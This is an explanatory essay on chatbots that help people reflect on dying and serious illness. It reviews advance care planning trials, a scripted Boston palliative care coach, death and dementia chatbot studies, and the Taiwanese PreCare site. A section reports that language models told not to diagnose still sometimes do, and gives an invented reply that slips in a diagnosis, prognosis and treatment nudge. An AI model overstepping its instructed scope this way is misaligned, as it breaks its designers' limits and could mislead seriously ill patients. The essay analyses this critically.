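# Chatbots in conversations about dying and serious illness: helping people reflect without diagnosing them

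## Why conversations about dying are rare, and what a chatbot could do in them

Chatbots for end-of-life conversations are computer programs that talk with people, by text or speech, about serious illness, death and the medical care they would want. The newer ones run on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text that write replies to what users type or say. Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *PreCare*, built three such assistants into a planning website in Taiwan. Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*, put a voice assistant on a tablet in a North American emergency department and instructed it to leave diagnosis, treatment advice and prognosis (the likely course of the illness and how long the patient is likely to live) to the clinicians. People also bring these worries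 to general-purpose chatbots, which weren't built for such conversations.

The argument for these chatbots is that doctors and patients rarely talk about dying, or do so very late, and that a chatbot can be available for as long as a patient wants to talk. The strength of this argument depends on what these conversations achieve and how much of them a chatbot can handle before it starts practising medicine.

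### An invented patient

Mr Novak, a hypothetical 76-year-old with heart failure, stays fairly well on tablets. At a routine visit, a nurse asks whether he has ever thought about the care he would want if he became too ill to say so. He hasn't, but over the next few weeks he reads a leaflet, talks to his daughter and comes back with questions. These steps are all part of advance care planning, which means thinking through, discussing and recording the care one would want if one could no longer decide. People need not be dying to do it, and most programmes invite healthy adults too.

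He then signs an advance directive, a legal document that records a patient's treatment wishes or names a surrogate, the person who makes medical decisions if the patient cannot. Taiwan and some other places call it an advance decision. He names his daughter as his surrogate and states that he does not want machines to keep him alive if he has no real prospect of getting home.

Two years later Mr Novak's heart is much weaker, and his clinic refers him to palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering and improve life at any stage of a serious illness. He keeps his cardiologist and his heart drugs. A palliative care doctor has a serious illness conversation with him, a structured talk in which a seriously ill person says what matters most to them so that their care can follow it. *Serious Illness Conversations in the Emergency Department for Older Adults* (Ouchi, Block and colleagues, 2025)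 reserves the term for people who probably have less than a year to live. Mr Novak tells the doctor that he could put up with a good deal of time in hospital if he can still sit in his daughter's garden afterwards. He dreads lying somewhere unable to recognise her.

Then one night he cannot breathe. By the time he reaches the emergency department he is confused from lack of oxygen, and a doctor who has never met him has minutes to choose between a breathing tube and care for comfort only. His daughter has the directive with her, but it does not settle the choice because nobody in the room knows whether he has a "real prospect" of getting home. She tells the doctor about the garden. They agree to use a tight-fitting oxygen mask for two days, without a tube, and then decide again.

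Situations like his are common. Hsu and colleagues cite research in which 42.5% of people needed a decision about life-sustaining treatment in their final days, and 70.3% of those, or about three in ten people overall, could not make it themselves. Surrogates without guidance are poor at choosing what the patient would want. Even spouses disagreed with the patient's own choice in up to 46.6% of cases. Ouchi and colleagues report that anywhere from 56% to 99% of patients have no advance directive that an emergency department can use.

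### How few people have the talk, and how late

To explain the need for their agent, Rahman and colleagues report that only 37% of seriously ill older adults have had a serious illness conversation with a physician, and that these conversations take place on average 33 days before death. Ouchi and colleagues give the same figures. Both figures are narrower than they look, and both come from Americans with cancer whom researchers followed in the 2000s.

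The 37% figure comes from interviews with 332 people with advanced cancer, whom researchers recruited at seven outpatient sites between 2002 and 2008. When they joined the study, 123 of them said they had discussed with their doctor the care they would want if they were dying. The participants' mean age was 58, so "older adults" is a loose description. They died a median of 4.4 months after joining, and the figure doesn't count any conversations they had during that time.

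The 33-day figure comes from a study of 2,155 people who learned between 2003 and 2005 that they had stage IV lung or colorectal cancer, which means it had spread to distant parts of the body. Researchers searched their medical records and interviewed them or their relatives. Among the 959 who had a recorded talk and then died, the first one came a median of 33 days before death (the later papers call this an "average"), and for a quarter of them it came in the last 13 days. If any discussion of hospice or resuscitation counts as a talk, 73% of all the patients had at least one, as did 87% of those who died during the study. So these data are much stronger evidence that the talks happen late than that they don't happen. Cancer specialists had recorded a talk with only 27% of their patients, and 55% of the first recorded talks took place during a hospital stay.

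Newer estimates vary widely depending on what counts as a conversation. Nouri, Davila and colleagues (2025), in *Advance Care Planning Motivators Among Adults With Serious Illness*, used a 2021 national US survey and found that about a third of seriously ill adults had discussed their medical wishes with a clinician, and 63% with someone close to them. They defined serious illness broadly, including asthma or depression if the person's health had declined over the past year. Kobylarz, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Advanced Care Planning Services Billing Encounters Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, used billing records, which leave out conversations that clinicians didn't charge for. Of the 2.2 million people on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, who died in 2019, 17.7% had a planning conversation that a clinician billed for in 2018 or 2019.

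*Electronic health record data to develop indicators of end-of-life care quality* reports that family doctors' records in England held a care plan for 27% of the people who died in August 2023, up from 19% in March 2019. Most of the rise came from care homes, and the share was 13% among people who died in hospital. The largest count of these conversations, in *End-of-life discussions reduce the utilization of life-sustaining treatments*, covers 381,207 adults with cancer who died between 2012 and 2018. Only 14% had discussed the end of life with a health professional, at a median of 34 days before death. The share rose from under 4% in the first three years of that period to about 25% in the last two.

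On some wards, staff talk about dying mostly with relatives rather than with the patient. *Patterns of Communication About Serious Illness* draws on 249 medical records. On the internal medicine ward, staff had talked about dying with 9 of 40 patients, at a median of two days before death. In 37 of the 40 cases, they had talked with the relatives without the patient present. These conversations can happen much earlier. In *Serious illness conversations and quality of end-of-life care*, only 63 of 311 people with blood cancers had a serious illness conversation on record, but those conversations took place a median of 204 days before death.

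### Why clinicians put it off

Conversations about dying are rare partly because clinicians lack time. Emergency physicians spend about 16 minutes in direct contact with a patient, Rahman and colleagues note, while the standard conversation guide often takes more than 20. In *Long-Term Effects of Individual-Focused and Team-Based Training on Health Professionals' Intention*, health professionals who had learned to hold these conversations rated their confidence between 7 and 8 out of 10 a year later, but they still reported too little time in appointments and had trouble finding the right moment and dealing with an uncertain prognosis.

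Some clinicians are unsure how long a patient will live, so they delay these conversations until the patient is nearer death and the prognosis is firmer, as *Improving communication of prognostic uncertainty in advanced illness* describes. A patient who looks well can make them even more reluctant. A haematologist in *Missed opportunities to promote flourishing in cancer care* remembered giving people dismal prognoses, and said that afterwards "I would look like a fool because they've lived for so long".

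Clinicians also fear doing harm. The physicians in *Perils and payoffs for patients in serious illness conversations* worried about causing distress and taking away hope. But there is little evidence of lasting harm. Among the 332 cancer patients behind the 37% figure, 8.3% of those who had had such a conversation met the criteria for major depression, compared with 5.8% of the rest. That difference could easily be due to chance, though with only 22 depressed patients in all, the study could have missed a modest real difference. Hospital patients in the British study *'It's given us the opportunity'* sometimes found the conversations upsetting but still thought them worthwhile, and the upset did not turn into prolonged distress.

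Patients also hesitate to raise the subject. People with heart failure fear that they will make the clinician uncomfortable or that their questions may affect their care, according to *Prognostic communication in heart failure*. In the survey that Nouri and colleagues used, 27% of those who had never written down their wishes did not know how to begin, and 25% did not want to think about sickness and death. Yet about half of the seriously ill people who had not told a clinician their wishes wanted to do so.

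A chatbot could help with some of these obstacles, though it does not make a prognosis more certain. It has time to talk, it can raise the subject for someone who does not know how, and nobody needs to worry about embarrassing it.

### Whether advance care planning works

All this assumes that the conversations do some good, and specialists disagree about that. The ACTION trial tested this in 23 hospitals in Belgium, Denmark, Italy, the Netherlands, Slovenia and the United Kingdom between 2015 and 2018. *Advance care planning in patients with advanced cancer* (Korfage, Carreras and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, which randomised whole hospitals so that patients in the comparison group would not learn about the programme from other patients. It enrolled 1,117 people with advanced lung or colorectal cancer, 442 in hospitals that offered planning conversations and 675 in hospitals that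 gave usual care. Certified facilitators, mostly nurses, followed a script covering the patient's understanding of the illness, their goals and beliefs, and their preferences for treatment. Patients could bring a relative and fill in a form afterwards. They had an average of 1.3 conversations, each lasting about an hour and a half.

About twelve weeks later, emotional functioning, the trial's measure of quality of life, had fallen by 1.8 points in the planning group and 0.8 in the other group, on a scale where 10 points is one standard deviation. Chance could easily explain a gap of that size (p = 0.59). The groups also did not differ in symptoms, coping, satisfaction with care or shared decision-making. But more patients in the planning group used specialist palliative care (37%, against 27%) and had a directive in their hospital file (10%, against 3%).

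Of the 303 patients who answered questions about the conversations, 67% found them quite or very helpful. More important for anyone building a chatbot, 46 patients (15%) found them quite or very distressing. The published figure is 16% because it adds two rounded percentages. In the planning hospitals, only 29% of the patients whom staff asked to take part joined, compared with 56% in the comparison hospitals, so some of those who would have found the conversations hardest probably did not take part. A chatbot that raises death with everyone who opens it may well upset a larger share.

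Morrison, Meier and Arnold (2021), in *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?*, set ACTION beside four other large trials, one of them in 360 nursing homes, and beside two broad reviews of earlier work. None of it showed that planning improves quality of life or makes the care people receive match their goals. Their explanation is that planning succeeds only if eight things all go right:

1. The patient can say what they value and which treatments would fit, in situations they have never been in.
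2. Clinicians can draw this out.
3. Somebody writes it down.
4. When the patient loses the capacity to decide, the directive or surrogate is available and the patient's views have not changed.
5. The surrogate decides as the patient would have.
6. Clinicians read the documents and bring them into the discussion.
7. They honour the wishes.
8. The health system pays for care that fits them.

Each of these conditions often fails. Preferences, for example, change with health, mood and understanding of the prognosis, as *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* explains, and people tend to assume that they will always want what they want now. Morrison and colleagues add that planning can do harm, because staff may rely on a directive on file instead of having the conversation they ought to have at the time. They suggest naming a surrogate early and putting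 the remaining effort into decisions when they arise.

Defenders of advance care planning answer that the trials measured the wrong things. Korfage and colleagues concede part of this. They note that an international panel of experts agreed in 2017 that quality of life is not the most appropriate outcome for planning, and that twelve weeks may be too soon to measure it, since any benefit would come when a patient deteriorates and somebody has to decide. *Improving Advance Care Planning for People with Parkinson's* blames the weak results on the limits of what researchers can measure, and suggests looking for the benefits through interviews with patients and bereaved carers. Rebecca Sudore, a geriatrician and a leading defender, told KFF Health News that the focus today is on conversations about goals and values, with documents secondary. UCSF Geriatrics' *Dr. Sudore and ACP Trialist Group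 published a Response in JAMA Viewpoint* describes the aim as preparing people and their care partners for communication and medical decisions. *Reimagining and rebranding advance care planning* accepts that the trials failed, except among people close to death, and proposes renaming the practice "Advance Care Preparation".

The reply is strong against ACTION alone, since it is hard to see why talking about a future emergency should lift anybody's mood within three months. It is weaker against the whole body of evidence, because the reviews also found no link with care that matched patients' goals, which is the outcome the expert panel preferred. That null result is itself uncertain, because nobody has a validated way of measuring the outcome. The nurse-led emergency-department trial by Ouchi and colleagues shows how much the findings depend on which outcome is measured. Among 141 patients,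 the conversation made no difference to how ready they felt, a month later, to talk to their doctor. After six months, clinicians had recorded the values of 31% of the patients who had the conversation and 13% of those who did not.

A chatbot can help with only some of the eight conditions. It can help people put their values into words and can write them down, but most of the rest depends on surrogates, clinicians and whoever pays for care at home. A study showing that patients finish the conversation and like it has tested only the earliest conditions.

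### Six things a reply can do

Suppose Mr Novak, some weeks before the emergency, tells a chatbot, "I get breathless walking to the kitchen now, and I don't want to end up on machines." The table lists six tasks a reply could take on, in rising order of medical authority, with an invented answer for each.

| Task | A reply that performs it |
|---|---|
| Explaining terms | "A ventilator pushes air into the lungs, usually through a tube in the windpipe." |
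| Drawing out values | "What worries you most about being on machines?" |
| Comparing options | "With a mask you can usually still talk. A tube means sedation, but it can carry someone through a worse crisis." |
| Estimating prognosis | "You probably have months, not years." |
| Diagnosing | "That sounds like fluid on your lungs." |
| Recommending treatment | "You should refuse the breathing tube." |

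A reflection aid helps people work out and express their values and wishes without judging their medical condition. It belongs in the first two rows. Some reflection aids use indirect questioning, which starts with easier subjects, such as what makes a good day, before moving to specific end-of-life situations. A diagnostic tool, which identifies the illness a person has or probably has, belongs in the fifth row. Whether a reflection aid should compare options is disputed. Describing a mask and a tube takes only general knowledge, but which of them would get Mr Novak home depends on his heart and lungs. PreCare goes as far as comparing options, while the emergency-department agent discusses only values.

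The tasks are much harder to tell apart in a kind, fluent paragraph than in a table. A chatbot might reply, "That sounds frightening. Breathlessness like this is common as heart failure advances, and many people at this stage find that comfort matters more than another hospital stay. What matters most to you?" The reply opens with sympathy and ends with a good question about values, but in between it attributes the breathlessness to his heart (a diagnosis), implies that he is near the end of his illness (a prognosis) and nudges him away from hospital (a recommendation). If the true cause is a chest infection, he may now stay at home with an illness that antibiotics would cure.

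A reflection aid can ask about the machines, but it should refer the breathlessness to a clinician. This is called deferral, and it takes some medical judgment. New breathlessness in a man with heart failure calls for a phone call today, so listing it under "questions for your next appointment" would be deferral but would leave him without the prompt help he needs. He is also refusing a treatment, which differs from a wish to hasten death, a seriously ill person's desire to die sooner than the illness would cause.

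Stopping early is also risky, because what people want depends on how long they think they have. Of the 332 cancer patients in the American study, all of whom died, 73% wanted to know their life expectancy and only 38% accepted that their illness was terminal. A tool that draws out wishes but never discusses prognosis may record the wishes of someone who is badly mistaken about their situation, which is one of the better arguments for letting AI do more.

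### What an instruction does to a language model

Designers keep a chatbot to its task with a scope limit, which is a rule about what it may not do, together with whatever enforces the rule. Often the enforcement is an instruction in plain English, such as "Do not diagnose". A language model writes its reply one word or fragment of a word at a time. It uses all the text so far, including the designer's instructions and the user's words, to calculate a probability for every fragment that could come next. The program picks one, usually at random but favoring the more probable fragments, then adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Because developers train these models to follow instructions, "Do not diagnose" makes a diagnostic sentence much less probable, but still possible. Each fragment also changes the probabilities for the next, so once a reply has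 begun "Breathlessness like this is usually", a cause is the most likely thing to follow. Nothing checks the finished reply against the rule unless the designer adds a separate check.

A small chance of error per reply adds up. Suppose, for illustration, that one reply in a thousand breaks the rule against diagnosing. A patient who receives ten replies has about a 1% chance of seeing a breach. Over a thousand replies, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Such a breach is a boundary violation. It may also be a hallucination, a false or unfounded statement that the model presents as fact. The two often occur together because a program that has not examined anyone has little to base a diagnosis on. Rahman and colleagues explicitly banned their model from diagnosing and trained it further on 500 example conversations, but it still produced diagnostic statements at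 a patient's bedside.

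## Three earlier experiments: a palliative care coach, a chatbot about death and a simulated future with dementia

The surest way to stop a chatbot from diagnosing anyone is to limit it to sentences its designers wrote beforehand. Timothy Bickmore, a professor at Northeastern University in Boston, and Michael Paasche-Orlow, a physician at Boston University, built a palliative care coach this way several years before LLMs came into general use. Later teams in Siegen, Germany, and Eindhoven, in the Netherlands, studied how talking with a chatbot affects people's attitudes towards death and dementia. All three projects produced some evidence that people will talk to a machine about these subjects, but much less evidence that these conversations change anything.

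### A coach that works from a script

The Boston coach is an animated character that patients talk to every day on a touch-screen tablet they take home. In Northeastern University's *Professor designs chatbot to help, comfort patients in last years* (2017), Bickmore said that patients usually get palliative care much too late, and estimated that a third of the patients doctors refer to hospice die within a week. He wanted to reach people as much as a year before death, to counsel them and identify those who needed palliative care. Designing the coach took more than a year of weekly meetings with Boston Medical Center.

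*Conversational Agents to Improve Quality of Life in Palliative Care*, a webinar summary from the US National Institutes of Health, lists six modules in the finished coach: symptoms, exercise, meditation, spiritual needs, advance care planning and storytelling. Nurses had a workstation that showed them alerts. According to *End-of-life chatbot aims to comfort terminally ill patients*, an article in Northeastern's student newspaper, The Huntington News, the coach asked patients from time to time about their health and notified a nurse if someone reported a problem that might need medical attention. The software therefore deferred to a nurse without relying on the patient to seek help.

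Patients answered by choosing from a menu. Suppose Mr Novak had such a coach, and it asked how his breathing had been since yesterday, with buttons for "better", "about the same" and "worse". If he taps "worse", the program shows the reply written for that button, perhaps that a nurse will hear about this today, and sends the alert. It doesn't calculate probabilities or compose text, so it cannot give a diagnosis unless the script contains one, whereas an LLM may occasionally diagnose even when instructed not to.

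The script limits what the coach can say. Because patients choose their answers from a menu, every answer has a prewritten reply, and the program never has to infer what a patient meant.

Clinicians can also read the whole script before any patient does, but checking every possible conversation is harder. If a script has ten questions with four possible answers each, and the branches rejoin after each answer, they need to read only ten questions and forty replies. But there are 4^10 routes through it, or a little over a million, and a line that is harmless on its own can mislead after a particular series of answers. For example, "Many people feel that way" is kind after a patient admits to being frightened, but dangerous after he reports chest pain. The scriptwriters can also include bad medical advice. They decide what the menu covers, and the Boston team's limits were fairly wide, allowing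 guidance on symptoms and exercise as well as questions about values.

Preset buttons limit what patients can say. Asked what matters most to him, Mr Novak might see buttons for "being at home", "avoiding pain" and "having more time". He would probably press the first, and his answer would leave out the garden, the detail that helped his daughter and the doctor in the emergency department. Buttons also suggest answers to people, so the results may reflect the options the designers wrote rather than what patients think. A patient who wants to say something the designers did not foresee, including that he wants to die, has no button for it.

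A designer could recover some of this by letting patients speak freely and using a language model only to choose the next prewritten line. The coach still could not invent a diagnosis, but it could misunderstand the patient and choose the wrong line. Keeping the patient's words would be useful only if somebody read them.

The team also tried giving the coach a personality. For a test of whether older patients would rather discuss spirituality with a character on a tablet or with a robot, they wrote a version that had a religious background matched to the patient's and could disagree with the patient. Dina Utami, one of the developers, told The Huntington News that this made the coach seem more like a human conversational partner. It probably does, but a program has no faith, so a dying person who takes comfort in sharing a faith with it is relying on something untrue. Menus don't prevent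 this, because the designers wrote the false background deliberately.

### The pilot

Utami, Bickmore and colleagues (2017), in *Talk About Death*, tested the coach with older adults. The Ladders, a careers website that covered the study, reported that the participants were 44 men and women aged 55 and over. They answered multiple-choice prompts about making a will, choosing a healthcare proxy (or surrogate) and arranging a funeral, and the coach asked some of them about their religious beliefs. All of them were comfortable discussing these topics with it. Afterwards they had less state anxiety (how anxious a person feels at that moment), less anxiety about death and a significantly stronger intention to make a will.

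These results are encouraging for a first test, but they support few conclusions. All 44 participants talked to the coach, so there was no comparison group. People who have agreed to discuss their own death with a machine are probably tense at the start, and would feel calmer afterwards almost regardless of what it said. People who can't bear the subject don't volunteer, which makes it less impressive that every participant was comfortable. The team also chose participants by age, not illness, so the pilot gives little idea of how people with months to live would react.

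The result about wills is the most concrete of the three, but a will disposes of property and doesn't guide a doctor. The Ladders also reports that participants would probably turn to a person to really prepare for the end of life. That suits a coach whose job is to get people started and then hand them over to someone else.

### A randomised trial with no published outcome

The team then set up a trial that could settle the question. Syfrah's copy of the trial's 2016 registration (NCT02750865) shows that Boston Medical Center began enrolling people in August 2017 and completed the trial in October 2022, with 367 participants. Patients had to be at least 21, speak English and have a clinician who would not be surprised if they died within a year. The investigators excluded people who were already in hospice or under the palliative care team, and anyone suicidal or homicidal. That last exclusion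 is normal and sensible, but it means that even a good result would not show how the coach responds to a suicidal patient.

Half the patients were to receive usual care alone, and the other half usual care plus a tablet with the coach on it for six months. The primary outcome was quality of life, measured by telephone every month with a 15-item questionnaire for palliative care patients. The researchers also planned to compare the groups' use of palliative care, hospital use, costs and mental health. PlainTrial's *Conversational Agents to Improve Quality of Life in Palliative Care* adds that each patient would join with a caregiver.

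It also describes a second randomisation among the patients with the coach. Some would get four functions (medication counselling, exercise, symptom management and stress relief), while the rest would also get spiritual needs and advance care planning. This is the better comparison for studying talk about dying, because it separates the effect of that talk from the effect of a daily reminder to exercise. It is unclear whether the investigators carried out this second randomisation, as the registry lists only the two main groups as study arms.

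The trial was big enough to find a moderate benefit. AI Analytics' *Conversational Agents to Improve Quality of Life in Palliative Care* reproduces the grant abstract, which gives a planned size of 182 patients per group. In a simple comparison of two groups of n people, the smallest difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% threshold is about 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations. With 182 patients per group, this is 0.29, conventionally a small to moderate effect. Splitting the coach group in two would leave about 91 patients in each half and raise the figure to 0.42. Deaths and withdrawals during the six months would raise both figures.

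The team does not appear to have published the trial's outcomes in the years since it ended. Trials go unpublished for many reasons, including people changing jobs (Paasche-Orlow moved to Tufts Medical Center), so the missing results don't show that the coach failed. But researchers are slower to publish disappointing results than good ones. The largest test of a chatbot of this kind currently provides no evidence for or against its use.

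A Dutch trial of a digital tool without a chatbot is a reason for some caution about what to expect. *Efficacy of the eHealth application Oncokompas* reports that researchers in six hospitals randomised 138 people with incurable cancer to use Oncokompas either immediately or after three months. The application, which helps patients manage their own palliative care needs, made no significant difference to patient activation (patients' knowledge, skills and confidence in managing their health), which is also one of the Boston trial's secondary outcomes. But with 69 people in each group, the Dutch trial could easily have missed an effect smaller than about half a standard deviation.

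Quality of life is also a more reasonable primary outcome for the Boston coach than it was for the planning conversations in ACTION, because the coach's modules on symptoms, exercise and meditation might well make the next month more bearable. But if quality of life did improve, those modules alone could be the reason.

### A before-and-after study in Siegen

The Siegen researchers came to the subject from technology design. Albers, Sadeghian and colleagues (2023), in *Dying, Death, and the Afterlife in Human-Computer Interaction*, reviewed 107 papers and found that designers had paid more attention to the bereaved than to the dying, and had hardly explored some important parts of dying, such as finding spiritual meaning in it. Ruben Albers and Marc Hassenzahl followed this with *Let's Talk About Death* (2024), in which 100 participants each spent about 25 minutes talking with a chatbot about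 death. Before and after the conversation, participants answered questions about their attitudes to death and their readiness to talk about it.

*Challenging Futures* (Khot, Arets and colleagues, 2025), the Eindhoven study, cites this work as highlighting the potential of chatbots to help people discuss a subject they often avoid. The cited work shows that 100 people could hold such a conversation. How strongly it shows that the conversation changed them depends on what else could have affected their answers.

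Researchers usually report a change like this as an effect size, the average change divided by the standard deviation, which lets readers compare results from different questionnaires. In a study with no control group, the effect size combines the effects of the chatbot and everything else that happened between the two measurements. Filling in a questionnaire about death makes people think about death. Participants can also guess what the researchers hope to find, and many will answer accordingly. Anyone who was in an unusually low mood for the first questionnaire will tend to score nearer their normal level on the second.

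Suppose readiness rises by 0.4 standard deviations among people who talk to a chatbot. The chatbot's own contribution is 0.1 if readiness also rises by 0.3 among people who only fill in the questionnaires, but 0.4 if it does not rise among them. A before-and-after study of chatbot users would show the same rise of 0.4 in both cases. Recruiting more participants would only measure that combined figure more precisely.

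The questionnaire on readiness is especially open to this problem. *Development and Validation of the Readiness for End-of-Life Conversations (REOLC) Scale* describes its three parts: readiness to think and talk about the end of life, knowledge of one's own obstacles and of what there is to discuss, and how well one's life fits one's values. Someone who has just talked about death for 25 minutes has good reason to report being ready to do so, but may not raise the subject with their family afterwards.

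A German experiment without a chatbot gives an idea of which effects remain when there is a control group for comparison. Von Blanckenburg, Leppin and colleagues (2021), in *Matters of Life and Death*, randomised 168 healthy adults to four groups. One group did a short exercise about their values from the perspective of the end of life, another did an exercise meant to motivate them to talk about the end of life, a third did both, and the fourth was the control. The researchers measured everyone before, immediately after and two weeks later.

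Readiness rose significantly more in the motivation group and the combined group than in the control group (p < 0.001). Group assignment accounted for about 8% of the variation in how people's readiness changed, a respectable effect for a short exercise. Two weeks later, the increase had lasted only in the combined group. None of the exercises had a significant effect on fear of death, fear of dying or acceptance of death.

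The exercise on values alone did not significantly outperform the control, though drawing out values is a reflection aid's main task. People may also need help seeing why they should talk and what stops them. None of the exercises reduced fear of death, which makes the fall in death anxiety in the Boston pilot look more doubtful. The coach could still have reduced it, since the two studies used different interventions and different people, but the pilot is weak evidence that it did because everyone talked to the coach, with no comparison group.

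### Lemon cheesecake in Eindhoven

Khot and colleagues, who did have comparison groups, wanted to know whether a chatbot could help people imagine living with dementia, and whether doing so would soften their attitudes towards the condition. They built two chatbots on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and gave participants four minutes to get the ten ingredients of a lemon cheesecake from one of them.

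One chatbot answered normally. The researchers instructed the other to behave like someone with severe dementia by repeating itself, losing the thread, struggling for words and producing false memories. They also gave it a list of ingredients described in roundabout language, such as "flavor essence from beans" for vanilla extract. Both chatbots kept their replies to 20 words and named one ingredient at a time. Before the chat, the researchers told some participants that they would be talking to themselves, 30 to 40 years older, and others that they would be talking to a stranger of that age called Robin. What participants were told did not change how the chatbot behaved. This two-by-two design produced four groups and let the team test each factor separately and in combination.

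The final sample was 168 people, 39 years old on average, recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The simulation made the task harder, as people who talked to the forgetful chatbot typically found six ingredients and the others seven or seven and a half (p = 0.03). But the groups did not differ significantly in any of the six attitudes the researchers measured, including discomfort around people with dementia, worry about developing it and fear of developing it. Telling people that the chatbot was their future self made no significant difference either.

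One result nearly reached significance (p = 0.057). Among people who thought they were talking to their future self, those with the forgetful chatbot rated people with dementia as less incapable than those with the normal one did (20.2 points against 22.1). Among people talking to Robin, the difference was reversed (22.0 against 20.9). It would make sense for people to judge a failing more kindly when it might become their own. But the team ran 18 tests, checking each of the six attitudes for an effect of the chatbot, of the framing and of the combination. On average, nearly one of the 18 would come out significant by chance alone. This result is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that participants in the future-self groups "could display a more accepting stance".

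The lack of an effect is not very informative either. With about 84 people on each side of a comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a difference smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. The chat lasted only four minutes, and a cash bonus for finding the most ingredients gave participants a reason to concentrate on baking. Several complained of feeling rushed. The experiment is fairly good evidence that a short, hurried chat does not greatly change people's views of dementia, but it does not show what a longer, calmer one might achieve.

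However, the 34 participants who had cared for someone with dementia were less uncomfortable around people with the condition than the other participants were. The difference remained after the researchers corrected for the number of factors in their analysis. Caring may have reduced their discomfort, or people who were less uncomfortable to begin with may have been more willing to provide care.

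Nine dementia researchers, including four from the team, judged the simulation convincing, but the team did not ask anyone with dementia. The team acknowledges that it could steer the language model but not control exactly what it wrote, and that the model probably found it easier to follow "repeat yourself" than an instruction to change its empathy. The team also thought the model was unlikely ever to show anger or frustration, because of OpenAI's policies. The simulation of severe dementia was therefore gentler than what many families experience, though one participant still thought the forgetfulness was overdone.

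### Hiding the subject

The consent form described the experiment as a study of how people perceive a chatbot and did not mention dementia. The researchers did not reveal that the chatbot had simulated dementia until the debriefing at the end, when they asked participants to consent again.

The researchers had a reasonable motive for not telling participants that the study was about dementia. People who know the topic bring their existing views of it, and will probably be patient with a forgetful chatbot because patience is obviously the right response. Participants who didn't know reacted as they might to a confused stranger on the telephone, and some were short with the chatbot.

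But hiding the subject also worked against the aim of the study. Khot and colleagues report that several participants found the chatbot slow and forgetful but did not connect this with dementia until they reached the questionnaire. For four minutes they thought they were using a bad chatbot, which is unlikely to have changed their view of dementia.

The concealment also raises an ethical problem. One participant's mother had died after seven years in care with dementia. Someone in that position might well have declined to spend four minutes with a simulation of dementia, especially one that claimed to be their own future self. Asking for consent again afterwards lets them withdraw their answers but doesn't spare them the experience. The paper says the concealment let people engage more openly, but it also recommends telling participants about a chatbot's purpose and limitations so that they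 understand what they are taking part in.

Concealment of this kind may be defensible in a brief experiment with healthy adults who are fully debriefed, but it would be much harder to defend in a tool for patients. Indirect questioning that opens with easy subjects is similar but milder, and it is honest only if patients know from the start where the conversation is going. Someone who thinks they are making small talk when they reveal what they could not bear to live without has not agreed to let that answer guide their medical care.

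### Feeling that one has reflected

Though the scores in Eindhoven did not differ, many participants wrote that the chat had made them think. It reminded some of relatives with dementia, and others felt for their older selves. One regretted having been impatient: "I don't think I was very kind and I should know better." The researchers see these remarks as support for using chatbots to help people think about difficult futures.

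The order of the questions weakens that support. Participants described what it had been like to talk to their future self, or to Robin, only after they had answered 39 questions about the stigma of dementia, worry about dementia and fear of Alzheimer's disease, which made the subject obvious. One participant first reported feeling no connection with the chatbot and having used it as a tool, and later wrote that "my future self had memory problems". The researchers describe this as a perception that evolved over the course of the interaction. But participants wrote all their answers after the chat had ended, and the questions about dementia came between the earlier answers and the later ones, so the questionnaire probably prompted some of the reflection.

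Even so, unchanged scores are not a good reason to dismiss what people report, since a person can think hard about something and end up where they began. If Mr Novak spends an hour considering life on machines and still does not want it, a questionnaire about his attitudes will show no change, yet he may now be able to give his daughter the explanation she will need. An attitude scale is a fair test of a chatbot that is supposed to reduce stigma, but a poor test of a reflection aid. A better test would be whether people can state their wishes more exactly afterwards, or whether their surrogates can predict those wishes more accurately.

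Reported benefit is also a poor guide to practical results. Judging ACTION by its patients' opinions of the conversations would have been too optimistic. The nurse-led conversations that Ouchi and colleagues tested got more patients' values on record, but they would have been abandoned if judged by how ready patients felt afterwards.

Finding out what people go on to do mostly means asking them again later. In *Discussing end of life wishes*, Abba, Lloyd-Williams and Horton (2019) evaluated workshops that encouraged healthy people in England to prepare for the end of life. They surveyed 498 people at the start and planned to question them again immediately after the workshop and three months later, when those who meant to act would have had a chance to do so. The Boston pilot's strongest practical result, a greater intention to make a will, was measured when participants had only just finished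 talking about wills. A telephone call three months later would have shown how many of the 44 had written one.

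## A planning website that asks about values: PreCare

PreCare, the Taiwanese planning website, uses a language model to ask people about their values. Unlike the Boston coach, which could ask only what its designers had written, the model makes up its own questions in response to what the person types. Hsu and colleagues tried to keep it on that subject with about a page of instructions. They published the instructions in full, so readers can compare them with what users reported.

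### Watching the professionals

Before the researchers built PreCare, the first author, who holds a medical licence, sat in on five consultations with three care-planning teams at the top-ranked hospital in Taiwan. Each team had a physician, a social worker and a nurse. The 18 patients came in groups with relatives or friends, and sessions lasted about an hour. The researchers then interviewed six of the professionals.

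The teams usually began by asking why the patient was thinking of signing an advance decision, and followed up on the answer. They explained one treatment at a time and stopped for questions after each, because patients often did not know what to ask. Before anyone signed, the teams explained how each choice would affect daily life, money and the family.

One social worker remembered a patient who said nothing during the consultation and chose to receive every treatment. The shocked relatives kept asking questions until they learned that the patient wished to die with dignity, and the patient then signed a new decision. Hsu and colleagues use the story to show why teams must explore values first, but it's also possible that the relatives persuaded a quiet patient to change the decision.

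Next, 14 volunteers tried a planning website that the researchers had built from features of existing ones. Several complained that nothing they typed made any difference. One said you could write that quality of life mattered more to you than its length, then choose aggressive resuscitation, and the site would not flag the contradiction. Others left the site to search the web, and one was unsure whether to believe the results.

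PreCare adds three assistants to the planning website. An interviewer asks about values on six pages, with topics from everyday pleasures to burial. A question-answering assistant explains the medical conditions and treatments that a Taiwanese advance decision covers. A reviewer then goes through the consequences before the user chooses whether to accept all treatments, try them for a time, refuse them all, or leave the decision to a surrogate.

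### Answers from a checked database

The question-answering assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to make hallucinations less likely. A program looks up relevant text and adds it to the model's input before the model writes its answer.

In the usual arrangement, designers cut their documents into short passages. A second model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks a question, the program turns it into a list of the same length and compares it with all the stored ones. If two lists, a and b, are pictured as arrows, a common measure of their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, (a · b) / (|a| |b|). This is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The program adds the few closest passages to the prompt with the question, and the chatbot's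 model writes the reply.

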